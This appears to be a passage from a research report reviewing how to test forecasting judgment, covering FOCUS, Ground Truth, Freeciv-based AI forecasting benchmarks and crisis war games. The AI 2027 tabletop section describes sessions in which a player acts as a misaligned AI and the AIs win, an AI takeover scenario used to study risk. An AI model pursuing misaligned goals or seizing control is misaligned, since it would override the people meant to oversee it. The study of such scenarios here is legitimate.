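Participants first noted what had happened in the factual game and looked for similar past cases that might indicate a plausible range of outcomes. They then set out a causal model with at least five factors, stating the direction and size of each effect, and spread their forecast over a set of possible answers. Finally, they discussed the results as a team, focusing on disagreements, and revised their forecasts.

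This left three people's forecasts to combine into one answer. Widmer and colleagues tried ten methods and compared each with an unweighted combination. A negative number means a smaller error:

| Basis for combining forecasts | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Several forecasts from each member, including earlier ones | −0.0066 |
| How well members followed the process | −0.0052 |
| Verbal engagement | −0.0047 |
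| Use of words typical of weighing opposing views | −0.0041 |
| Scores on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking | −0.0023 |
| Members' confidence in themselves | −0.0009 |
| Performance in training | −0.0007 |
| Own and teammates' confidence together | +0.0007 |
| Accuracy about what actually happened | +0.0019 |
| Teammates' confidence in each member | +0.0034 |

The best method included people's earlier forecasts, even though the final ones had the benefit of discussion. Widmer and colleagues note that participants had done most of their analysis before the first forecast, so it was not a wild guess. Discussion may also have led teammates to share a mistake, which the earlier forecasts would help to offset.

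Giving more weight to people who were accurate about what actually happened made the team's answers slightly worse. In this test, at least, accuracy about the actual game did not show who had the best judgment about the alternative.

But all the differences are tiny. If these are Brier scores, the largest gain is roughly what a forecaster gets by saying 71% instead of 70% for an event that happens. The table has no margins of error, and one of ten methods compared on the same answers will come first even if all are equally good. The results give no reason to weight people by factual accuracy, but they are too weak to show that doing so is harmful.

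### What FOCUS left behind

A poster is little public output for a programme of this size. Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum* gives the value of the company's FOCUS project alone as $4.5 million, including an option, and other contractors had their own projects. In December 2020, IARPA's programme page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, listed no publications and referred readers to Google Scholar.

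IARPA states that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary gives no scores. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the competing methods worked best, or whether any beat unaided judgment by a useful margin. When Karger and colleagues cited FOCUS in their 2022 plan for exercises in simulated worlds, they had a precedent for the idea but little published evidence that it works.

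### Explaining, predicting and prescribing

Ground Truth published much more. Over 30 months, a team led by the University of Chicago and another led by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory studied all four societies. In each of the programme's three phases, both teams took three tests on every society, which required them to explain what caused what, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions to bring about a desired result.

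For the first test, each team drew its own causal graph of the world, and the organisers compared it with the builders' graph. They measured recall, the share of the true causal links that the team found, and precision, the share of the team's links that were true. If a society has 100 causal links and a team draws 50 links, of which 10 are right, the team's recall is 10% and its precision is 20%. Both measures are needed because a team can get high precision by drawing only the few links it is sure of.

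For the other two tests, the main measure was the share of a team's answers that fell within a range the organisers considered acceptable. Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, report these results for the two teams:

| Test | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | True variables found | 6% | 62% |
| Explain | True causal links found | 0% | 27% |
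| Explain | Proposed causal links that were true | 0% | 43% |
| Predict | Predictions in the acceptable range | 4% | 75% |
| Prescribe | Prescriptions in the acceptable range | 25% | 100% |

Even the best explanation missed nearly three-quarters of the causal links. In the first phase, every variable the Chicago team named in the conflict world existed, but the team had found only 7% of the variables and none of the links between them. Teams missed some links because they hadn't found the variables those links connected.

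The conflict world, with its insurgency, food shortages and unrest, was the closest of the four to a security crisis. The organisers could not grade the predictions and prescriptions for it because of a problem with the simulation's results, so those scores cover only the city, the financial governance system and the hurricane.

### Data, complexity and practice

Naugle and colleagues expected complex worlds to lower scores and more data to raise them, but the programme's history made both ideas hard to test. The organisers had planned to make the worlds more complex in each phase. According to *DARPA Ground Truth Program Overview* (Naugle, 2020), however, the research teams were less accurate in the first phase than the organisers had hoped, and were frustrated by the limits on data. The organisers therefore relaxed those limits in the second phase and kept the worlds almost the same. In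 the third phase, they increased both complexity and data.

Averaging the published scores over the teams and worlds gives a rough picture of what followed:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Original | Almost unchanged | More complex |
| Data | Tight limits | Much more | Full data for predicting and prescribing |
| Causal links found | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Predictions in range | 21% | 16% | 43% |
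| Prescriptions in range | 58% | 61% | 78% |

Predictions were better in the third phase, but the extra data may not be the reason. By then the teams also had two phases of practice, and they were answering different questions about worlds that kept some of their earlier rules. In the second phase, the average prediction score fell even though the teams had much more data and the worlds hardly changed.

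Teams made better predictions in worlds with more tangled causes, the opposite of what Naugle and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the programme's progression may explain this, because complexity also rose over time, along with data and experience. Complexity and programme phase were therefore confounded, so nobody could separate their effects. No measure of how much data a team had gathered was significantly related to its success at predicting or prescribing.

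A third research team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, provided a cleaner comparison in the first phase by applying its own methods to the data that each of the other teams had collected, and then to everything the simulations had produced. With the full data, it did better in the conflict world and in the hurricane world, where the share of causal links it found rose from about 15% to 26%. It did worse on every measure in the financial world, and its results in the city were mixed. The programme found no general gain from more data.

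Full data also created extra work. In *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022), the Chicago team describes having to manage hundreds of gigabytes in the third phase after struggling with too little data in the first two. The city simulation recorded its residents every five minutes for several simulated years. The team often felt safest asking for the most detailed records available because it didn't know how quickly the important processes worked.

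### Successful prescriptions without understanding

In the second phase, 4% of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions about the city and 100% of its prescriptions fell within the acceptable range. The Chicago team's figures were 35% and 100%. How could both teams give such good advice about a society they predicted so badly?

The grading partly explains why prescriptions scored higher than predictions. According to Naugle's overview, the organisers judged a prediction by how far it was from the simulated outcome, and a prescription by how much of the distance from the starting point to the target it covered. A policy can move a society in the right direction even if its author doesn't know exactly where the society will end up. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the higher score for prescribing does not mean that prescribing is easier in general.

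The Chicago team's prescription for the city shows another reason. The team had to choose 200 residents who would have as many friends as possible after being left alone in the city for a month. The score was their average number of friends in the final week, and a random group scored 5.05. Before submitting an answer, the team could ask the builders to test four groups and report the scores.

For the first trial, the team drew a sample that matched the population in age, education and income. They chose the next two samples using other ideas about friendship, such as the importance of living nearby. These three samples scored between 5.87 and 6.36. For the fourth, a team member trained in geography looked for clusters of homes, giving more weight to homes whose residents had many friends. That sample scored 15.04, almost three times the random result.

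The team had also opened the problem to outsiders through TopCoder, a website for programming contests. One entry used a clustering method similar to the team's, which reassured the team about its approach. The team adjusted its choice based on that entry and scored 14.10, slightly below its own best trial.

At that stage the team had found only 12% of the city's causal links. It succeeded because it could test its ideas in the same world in which they would be graded, and one idea worked. Naugle and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between how well a team explained a world and how well it later made predictions or prescriptions. The teams told the researchers that their methods for predicting and prescribing largely ignored the causal graphs.

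Trial runs make a prescription score hard to interpret as evidence of policy judgment, because nobody will be able to try four AI oversight policies on the real world before choosing one. Four trials would also have been nearly useless if the goal had been to prevent a rare disaster. The toy company, with its 1% annual risk, gets through four years without a catastrophe 96% of the time, or 98% with the better reviewer, so four clean trials would give almost no evidence about which reviewer to choose. Organisers who want to test policy judgment should therefore either forbid trial runs or report scores with and without them.

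### Keeping builders and participants apart

The research teams had to communicate through the evaluation team. They did not know who had built the worlds, and for the first year they did not know about each other. After each test, participants learned how much of their graph was right but not which parts. Some still tried to get the causal rules from the builders, which suggests that the precautions were necessary.

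Keeping the researchers separate from the builders protected the test, but it also meant they couldn't clear up misunderstandings in ordinary conversation. One variable in the city had a name indicating that a resident had a child. Researchers inferred that the city contained families, but the variable only raised the resident's expenses. The builders renamed their variables in the second phase to prevent such mistakes.

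The Chicago team also missed an entire process for eating, because its members thought they understood eating from the other data on the residents' behaviour. In the third phase, eating turned out to be crucial to how disease spread. In the conflict world, the team assumed that people pursued stable goals, but the simulated actors' goals changed with their experiences and surroundings. Graziul and colleagues write that the rules of that world were fairly intuitive once revealed.

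An organiser who wants to test judgment about AI would have to decide how much participants can use what they already know. If the variables have familiar names, participants will draw on their knowledge of real companies and governments, and may lose points for beliefs that are true of the real world but not of the simulation. Meaningless names avoid that problem, but they also make knowledge about AI irrelevant, so the test mostly measures data analysis. A reasonable compromise is to keep the familiar names and have the intermediary define every variable precisely, so that participants don't lose points for misreading a label.

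Secrecy also left the Chicago team knowing so little about the purpose of the exercise that its members began to suspect DARPA had an undisclosed goal, and wondered which kinds of work would count as productive. An organiser can avoid these problems by hiding the rules of the world while being open about the purpose of the test and the scoring.

The two sides still had one contact during grading, because the builders decided which variable in a team's graph corresponded to which variable in their code. A team might call something "wealth" that the code called "savings", and the builders had to decide whether that counted as a match. In a future test, two people who know neither the team nor its score could make these matches independently.

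### Many people, few results

Hundreds of people took part in Ground Truth, but the main analysis of its predictions rests on 18 scores, one for each combination of two teams, three worlds and three phases. The prescriptions provide another 18. Naugle and colleagues acknowledge that so few scores gave them little statistical power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect.

The researchers nevertheless looked for combinations of factors that might explain the scores, choosing from 22 candidates that described the worlds, the data and the teams' causal understanding. The best combination accounted for 66% of the variation in prescription scores, and causal understanding seemed to matter a great deal in it. But with more candidate factors than scores, some combination is likely to fit well by chance. The researchers used statistical penalties for overfitting, which reduce this risk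 but do not remove it. They concluded that the data did not strongly support any of their hypotheses, and that better-controlled studies might be needed to settle them.

To measure the effect of complexity, organisers need many worlds that differ in one respect at a time, with each team randomly assigned to receive more or less data. Adding a thousand people to the same four worlds would have revealed little about that effect. Organisers could afford to run more worlds if each were simpler.

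At the pace of the FOCUS teams, answering the 210 questions needed to tell forecaster A from forecaster B would take about 140 hours, even if the questions were independent. The FOCUS questions came in groups of six about the same scenario, so a team that misunderstood one scenario could get several wrong at once. Scoring forecasts against frequencies from many runs would reduce the number of questions needed.

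Participants also have to stay until the end. In CREATE, an earlier IARPA programme, the agency's testers relied on volunteers who received no significant payment. *Individuals vs. BARD* reports that so many dropped out that the testers stopped the experiment early, without any statistically useful data. The developers of BARD, one of the four reasoning systems in the programme, had expected this and ran their own smaller study with properly paid participants.

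### From simulated societies to real ones

The Ground Truth worlds had to be plausible, with people who interact, form groups and affect their surroundings. Their builders were not trying to reproduce any real society, and the organisers discouraged them from describing the worlds as copies of anything. Naugle and colleagues write that the causal structures "have not been real-world validated" and that more research is needed to understand how far the results carry over to real societies. The Chicago team's clustering method found sociable residents in one simulated city, but nobody tested whether it would find them in a real one.

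The organisers considered that question outside the scope of the first programme, but they outlined a study to answer it. Researchers would choose a real social system, simulate it, and measure how closely the simulation matched it. They would then apply the same research methods to both and see whether the methods that did well in the simulation also did well in reality.

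## Testing AI forecasters in a strategy game

FOCUS and Ground Truth ended with few results, partly because people need hours to study a world and answer questions about it. AI models can answer thousands of questions at little cost, so organisers who test them are more likely to run short of worlds than of answers. ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, has 6,965 forecasting questions about just 11 games.

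### From a saved game to a forecast

In each game, several computer-controlled civilisations found cities, do research, trade and fight. Forecasters read a report that describes the game at turn 60 in roughly 300 lines and six maps. In one game, the Komi civilisation has 19 cities at that point and its treasury has grown from 50 gold to 261, while two of its four rivals hold no territory. The researchers generate the rest of the game but keep it hidden from the forecasters. Because they created the games for the test, the outcomes cannot be in any model's training data.

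Many questions come in pairs. In one pair, the forecaster gives a probability for "Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240?" and five quantiles for "How many cities will Komi have at turn 240?" The quantiles are the numbers that the forecaster thinks the answer has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The questions cover every thirtieth turn from 90 to 270.

### Scoring a five-number forecast

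The yes-or-no questions use the Brier score. For the five-number forecasts, Lee and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual outcome, F(z) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be z or less, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At any single value of z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or less?", and the CRPS adds up those scores over every possible z. A perfect score is zero, and the score is in the same units as the forecast, such as cities or gold. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

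Five quantiles don't pin down the whole of F, so researchers have to approximate. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, a larger Freeciv benchmark from October, calculate a "pinball loss" for each quantile and take twice the average. If q is the forecast and τ is its level, such as 0.9, the loss is

τ × (y − q) when the outcome is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) when the outcome is below q

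Suppose a civilisation has 300 gold at turn 60. Forecaster C expects little change by turn 240, and the treasury ends up at 450:

| Quantile | C's forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.10 × 350 | 35 |
| 25% | 200 | 0.25 × 250 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 300 | 0.50 × 150 | 75 |
| 75% | 400 | 0.75 × 50 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 500 | 0.10 × 50 | 5 |

The average loss is 43, so C's score is 86 gold. If C had answered 300 with certainty, it would have been 150. Lee and colleagues divide gold scores by 2,000, city scores by 40 and technology scores by 60 so that they can average them, which would turn C's 86 into 0.043. (They join the quantiles with straight lines and calculate the integral, so their figure would differ somewhat.)

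The loss on the top quantile, set at 90%, is 90 if the outcome is 100 gold above it but only 10 if the outcome is 100 gold below. This asymmetry is fair because the outcome should land below that quantile nine times in ten. But a forecaster can overshoot by any amount, and a top quantile of one million gold would by itself add about 40,000 to C's score.

### Results from eleven games

Lee and colleagues ran 30 models on 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 31 models on 2,310 five-number questions. Among nine models they examined closely, the average Brier score ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The nine models averaged 0.205 at turn 90 but 0.287 at turn 210, so their longer-range forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. All nine scored below 0.032 on questions about facts in the report they were given, so misreading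 was not the main cause.

A Brier score of 0.220 is hard to judge because each question resolves on a single continuation of the game. If every event had a 33% chance, a forecaster who knew that would still average 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22. Scoring forecasts against many seeds is still only a proposal, but Li and colleagues partly did this for their own questions by rerunning 92 saved positions eight times each to estimate the best achievable score. A forecaster with full knowledge of the saved game could have improved on the base rates by about 0.108 Brier points, while the best model improved on them by 0.025.

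Each game also has more than 400 yes-or-no questions, but they provide less evidence than 400 independent questions would, because one event can change many answers. If one civilisation conquers another at turn 100, the answers to dozens of later questions change together. Two models' scores could therefore differ because of how a few wars turned out.

Lee and colleagues also piloted the task with ten members of the public, who spread probabilities over five ranges for 24 questions about two games. The average individual scored 0.171 on the scaled CRPS, the group's combined forecast scored 0.154, and spreading the probability evenly over the ranges scored 0.152. The pilot shows that people can complete the task, but it doesn't provide a useful human standard for judging the models.

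### "What if" questions and placebos

For the "what if" questions, the researchers edited copies of the saved games, either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. They scored each model's forecasts from both before and after it learned of the change against the edited game. All nine models improved, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

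A model might change its answer merely because the question contains an "if". To test this, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition with no content. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165, whereas the real condition, a switch to a republic, raised it to 0.360. The model was evidently responding to the change itself, but 0.360 is a very poor score, since answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Learning about a change can improve a forecast of the edited game and still leave it worse than that baseline.

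CivWorldBench uses a stricter placebo, a trivial change of the same kind as the real one. Li and colleagues ran four continuations from each eligible saved position: one unedited, one repeat of the unedited run, one with the real change and one with the placebo. For example, they raised a civilisation's aggression by 90 points in one copy and by 3 in another. Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, with Claude Opus 5 right 65% of the time in the main setting. But they predicted the size of effects so badly that, in that setting, every model would have scored better by predicting no effect. Even the model that best distinguished real changes from trivial ones shifted its forecasts roughly four-fifths as much for the trivial ones.

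Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol calculation tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. With these, the model reacted much less to trivial changes and predicted more accurately than a forecast of no effect. An AI adviser on oversight policy would have no comparable manual for how developers respond to a new rule, so its estimates of the size of a policy's effect deserve less trust than its predictions of the direction.

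Luck also accounts for part of the difference between an edited game and an unedited one, because even a trivial edit can change which random numbers the game uses next. Li and colleagues found that, on average, games with trivial edits differed from the unedited games a little under half as much as games with new random seeds did.

### Agreement with real-world forecasting

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of real questions, offers a check on whether skill at Freeciv means anything elsewhere. Across the 30 models that took both tests, the rank correlation between their Brier scores was 0.43. A 95% confidence interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which makes the error in a correlation roughly normal, with a small correction (the 1.06) for ranks:

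arctanh(0.431) ± 1.96 × √(1.06 / (30 − 3)) ≈ 0.461 ± 0.388

Converting back gives an interval from about 0.07 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be close to zero or quite strong. The calculation treats the models as independent, but many are related models from the same company, so the real uncertainty is larger. The correlation also varies with how far ahead the forecast looks. It is 0.63 at turn 90, 0.17 at turn 210 and 0.48 at turn 270.

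General capability could account for much of the agreement between ForecastBench-Sim and ForecastBench. ForecastBench-Sim scores correlate at 0.48 with an index of general capability, and ForecastBench scores correlate with it at 0.68. If general capability were all the two tests shared, we would expect their scores to correlate at about 0.33 (0.48 × 0.68). That leaves little evidence of a separate forecasting skill that carries over from the game to ForecastBench.

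Li and colleagues report higher correlations, from 0.79 to 0.95, between CivWorldBench's overall score and three real-world forecasting leaderboards. They conclude that the benchmark can serve as a proxy for real-world forecasting ability. But each comparison includes only four to six models, and in most of them a general capability index predicts the leaderboard better than CivWorldBench does. For example, on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the index's correlation is 0.99 and CivWorldBench's is about 0.87.

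### More capable models and worse long-range forecasts

More capable models don't always forecast better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared 28 models' five-number forecasts on ForecastBench-Sim with their scores on the same general capability index. At turn 90, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.67. By turn 270, the correlation was −0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero. The pattern does not depend on near-duplicate models, since the correlation was −0.68 when only the most capable model from each of 16 release lines was included.

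The reversal appeared for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can collapse. It didn't appear for the number of technologies, which never falls, or for the overall score. Much of the reversal came from treasury. The correlation for the other three alone was −0.26, which chance could explain.

Collapse is also common in these games. In 91% of cases, a treasury fell more than 40% from its peak, and territory, population and city counts declined in 35% to 48%. The test therefore measures judgment about growth that often collapses, not about rare disasters. Models still badly underestimated the collapses. They gave treasuries only a 10% chance of being below a certain level in the last 30 turns of the forecast period, but about half were below it.

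To find where the more capable models lost points, Merrill and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each quantile. For the 90% quantile, it fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while for the 10% quantile it stayed near zero. More capable models detected the growth and raised their top quantiles, which were then far too high when the growth ended. Their ranges were wider than those of less capable models, so they were not overconfident in the usual sense. By turn 270, only 61% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantile on average, and the more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. They allowed for growth more often when it was needed, but set their top quantiles so high that they lost more points on the misses than they gained.

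Freeciv is too complex to show which feature of the games causes this, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in a simpler world, where each day's new infections depend on how many people are infected and how many are still susceptible. Cases grow exponentially until a health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The models saw 60 days of rising case counts as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. In a control with straight-line growth and a similar sudden drop, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61, so a sudden drop alone is not enough to produce the effect.

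The test lacks a control in which exponential growth never stops. Every simulated epidemic eventually declines, so allowing for continued growth can only worsen a forecaster's long-range score. Merrill and colleagues argue that series with unbroken growth would add no information about the cause, but they would show how much the same high quantiles improve the score when growth continues. Anyone choosing an AI forecaster for a fast-growing technology would want to know that.

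The researchers also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both size and post-training made the problem worse. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemic cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but never on the straight-line series. In these tests, the researchers sampled ten continuations of each series instead of asking for quantiles, so the five-number format alone doesn't explain the effect.

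### Why yes-or-no questions hide the problem

Suppose the treasury of the civilisation with 300 gold reaches 450 in three games out of four and falls to zero in the other. Forecaster D gives the same 10% quantile as C but expects rapid growth, and answers 100, 300, 600, 2,000 and 5,000.

| | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of more than 300 gold | 50% | 75% |
| Average Brier score on that question | 0.25 | 0.19 |
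| Average CRPS | about 120 gold | about 460 gold |

D scores better on the yes-or-no question because growth is more likely than not, and it would still score better if its top quantile were five million. But D's CRPS is nearly four times as bad.

The models' actual forecasts show the same contrast. Merrill and colleagues converted the five-number forecasts for the four collapsible quantities into yes-or-no probabilities. More capable models did better on the Brier score (correlation +0.50) but worse on the CRPS for the same forecasts (−0.51). Moving the threshold made little difference. In a test on measles data, more capable models still had better Brier scores when the threshold was a level that only a tenth of outcomes exceeded. The researchers recommend either a score that covers the whole distribution or yes-or-no questions about much more extreme levels.

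This limits what we can learn from results on real questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn. Even a fair tie on single probabilities would leave the upper tail untested, but the institute planned to add quantile questions alongside the new round.

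### Checking the finding on real data

A pattern in Freeciv could be a quirk of Freeciv. Merrill and colleagues had narrowed the cause to growth that is faster than linear and may suddenly break, so they could look for it in real series with that shape. They again showed the models unlabelled numbers:

| Real series | Sample | Longest forecast | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
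| US measles, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| US house prices from 2006 | 19 cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes | 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

(The COVID-19 and hyperinflation correlations combine several forecast ranges.)

The measles result is the most informative because the researchers used every state and season with adequate data. They chose the other three subjects knowing that growth had broken, so those results confirm the pattern but don't show how often it would cause trouble. As in Freeciv, the measles correlation started out positive, at +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead.

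The measles forecasts also complicate the explanation. At 16 weeks, an average of 79% of actual case counts were above the models' 90% quantile, so the models usually forecast too few cases. The more capable models made that mistake less often, but they scored worse on average because some of their forecasts were far too high. Three models had average errors above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best. A health department choosing a model would need to know whether its forecasts would be slightly bad every season or occasionally absurd, which the department can't learn from an average CRPS.

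Finding the effect in influenza data could have shown that it was a feature of disease data in general. The correlation was +0.14 on modern US data and +0.22 on historical data, neither distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had specified the growth-and-break condition before testing either disease. But influenza also rises and falls in waves, and they attribute the null result to its peaks not overshooting enough. Because they set no minimum overshoot in advance and the historical test had only seven models, the null result is consistent with their account but doesn't strongly support it.

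A pattern and the condition that produces it carried over from Freeciv to house prices, and this did not require their rates of collapse to match. The check was possible because the house-price series had already ended, whereas AI development is still under way.

Models tested on real data may also remember what happened, a problem that simulated worlds avoid. When the researchers named the country and starting date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. Either better judgment or memory of the pandemic from training data could explain the change. Naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

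It is still unclear why a model would fail to use information it has. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of forecasting models and got probabilities that were better calibrated than the ones the models stated. They also found that the forecasts were largely fixed before any written reasoning began. If that holds for growth series too, a warning that a model writes while reasoning may come too late to change the answer.

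### Newer models and other tests

The newest model in Merrill and colleagues' study was Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues' CivWorldBench covers later models and 475 worlds. More capable models made better numerical forecasts in all three of its settings, with rank correlations from 0.67 to 0.92. This may not contradict the earlier study, because CivWorldBench scores treasury and population on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks large overshoots. Forecaster D's average score would be only 16% worse than C's on that scale. Raw error matters more to a hospital working out how many beds it needs, though someone who only needs the order of magnitude may prefer the logarithmic score. We can't tell whether the newer models have overcome the problem of large overshoots until somebody scores them both ways.

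Other tests from 2026 would probably miss it. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which covers forecasts under interventions, collects only median forecasts from language models because requests for many quantiles caused persistent formatting errors. *SocietyBench* (2026) uses five real events but replaces names and shifts dates so that models can't recall what happened. *FutureSim* replays the news from January to March 2026. Its best AI agent was right 25% of the time, and many agents were worse calibrated than a predictor that never changes its answer. Neither *SocietyBench* nor *FutureSim* can rerun its events to measure how often an outcome occurs.

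Li and colleagues also checked whether good forecasters give good advice. Four models advised the same AI player in 36 worlds. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster, but the player did slightly worse with Kimi K3's advice than when the player reviewed its own plan. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped. Four advisers are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason to test forecasting and policy advice separately.

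CivWorldBench does not test forecasts of rare disasters either. Li and colleagues kept a yes-or-no question only if the event happened in 10% to 90% of comparable cases, the same range as in Tetlock's tournaments, and included that rate in the question. Eight reruns per position are also far too few to measure the probability of a rare event.

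## Crisis games with human and AI players

Crisis games include the AI companies, safety teams and emergency cabinet meetings that Freeciv lacks. People play leaders and decide what to do as an AI race, a pandemic or a war unfolds, and in some recent games language models play every part. These games are much closer than Freeciv to the catastrophes that worry forecasters. Whether a game can supply a true answer to score a forecast against depends on who decides what happens after each move and whether anyone can replay it from the same start.

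### Umpires, scripts and rules

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says a war game has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Such games can differ in who decides the consequences.

In a seminar game, experts talk through a scenario and say what they would do, and a group of umpires, known as the white cell, decides what happens next. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, point out that umpires can introduce bias and that nobody can exactly recreate the conditions of such a game. Organisers also tend to hold each game only once, usually with players from similar backgrounds. If a game ends in nuclear war, the cause may be the players, the umpires or chance, and nobody can tell which from a single session.

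In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials responding to an emergency that the organisers wrote in advance. The session may end when the participants agree on a response, without anyone deciding whether it worked. But organisers also use the term for games with dice and a winning side.

In an experimental war game, fixed rules decide the outcome. The organisers randomly assign players to different starting conditions, change one thing at a time and run the game many times. SIGNAL, which Letchford and colleagues built to study nuclear escalation, has three fictional countries, and every economic, military or diplomatic move has a defined cost and effect. Thousands of people have played it in hundreds of games. The designers gave up some realism to keep the scenario simple enough to isolate causes.

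### Games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a game about an AI race in which players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), academics have been developing it since 2019, and people play it around a table with cards and dice. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, who call it a way of exploring possible AI futures, base their account on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Because the designers kept refining the game and the facilitators helped to shape each session, the games aren't 43 runs from one starting state, and the share that ended badly isn't a reliable estimate of how often the race would.

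The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, built a tabletop exercise around similar questions. One version, which the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, starts in January 2028, when a leading US company has an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Participants play the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team and others, and the game advances month by month. According to a teaching guide, *AI 2027*, the project's best-known scenario, drew on roughly 25 such exercises. More sessions have probably been run, since the project's *About Us* page invites others to run the exercise.

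The person playing the AI may draw its goals from a distribution that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. In one session, the organisers made the US government unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily by pausing development. In another, they gave those traits to China instead, and the AIs won easily. The share of sessions that end in an AI takeover therefore depends heavily on which distribution of goals the organisers choose and how they brief each government.

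RAND, a US research institute, has run the largest programme. According to its page on *"Day After" AGI Games*, it has held hundreds of simulations of crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Three reports titled *Infinite Potential* cover these games. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe the format, in which a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads participants through what an acute national crisis means and what to do about it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council recommends a US response. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. For *Insights from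 table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) held one session each with German, Dutch and French officials. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

These disasters are scripted, so their frequency in the exercises doesn't measure how likely they are. All ten virus exercises, for example, include a pandemic. An analyst could count how often groups recommend a particular response, but four runs are very few for that. If exactly half of all such committees would favour shutting down a data centre, four committees picked at random would still all agree, for or against, one time in eight.

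RAND presents the games as a way to anticipate risks, test strategies and practise decisions. But when a session ends with a recommendation, the participants have tested the strategy only against one another's objections, and nobody has observed whether it works.

### What randomised games can test

Experimental games can answer questions about causes. The designers of SIGNAL wanted to know whether nuclear weapons with low yields or other tailored effects make nuclear use more likely. Some strategists expect such weapons to strengthen deterrence, while others expect them to blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. Random assignment creates comparable groups with and without the weapons, which a single session can't provide. History offers little help. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a paper on war games about the same weapons, quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan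 on the lack of any evidence since 1945 about how events unfold once someone uses a nuclear weapon.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a similar design to study cyber attacks on nuclear forces. Their 580 players formed 115 groups, in locations including Bangkok and Bergen. Each group had a way to hack its rival's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both, or neither. The games produced no evidence of an immediate incentive to strike first, although one theory holds that fear of being hacked pushes leaders to do so.

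In the game's first scenario, 36 of the 101 groups with recorded gender make-up put nuclear forces on alert, and none used nuclear weapons. By the rule of three, which gives an approximate 95% confidence bound, the chance that such a group would use them could still be nearly 3%. Although this is one of the larger experiments of its kind, it is too small to distinguish a negligible risk of nuclear use from one that would alarm any government.

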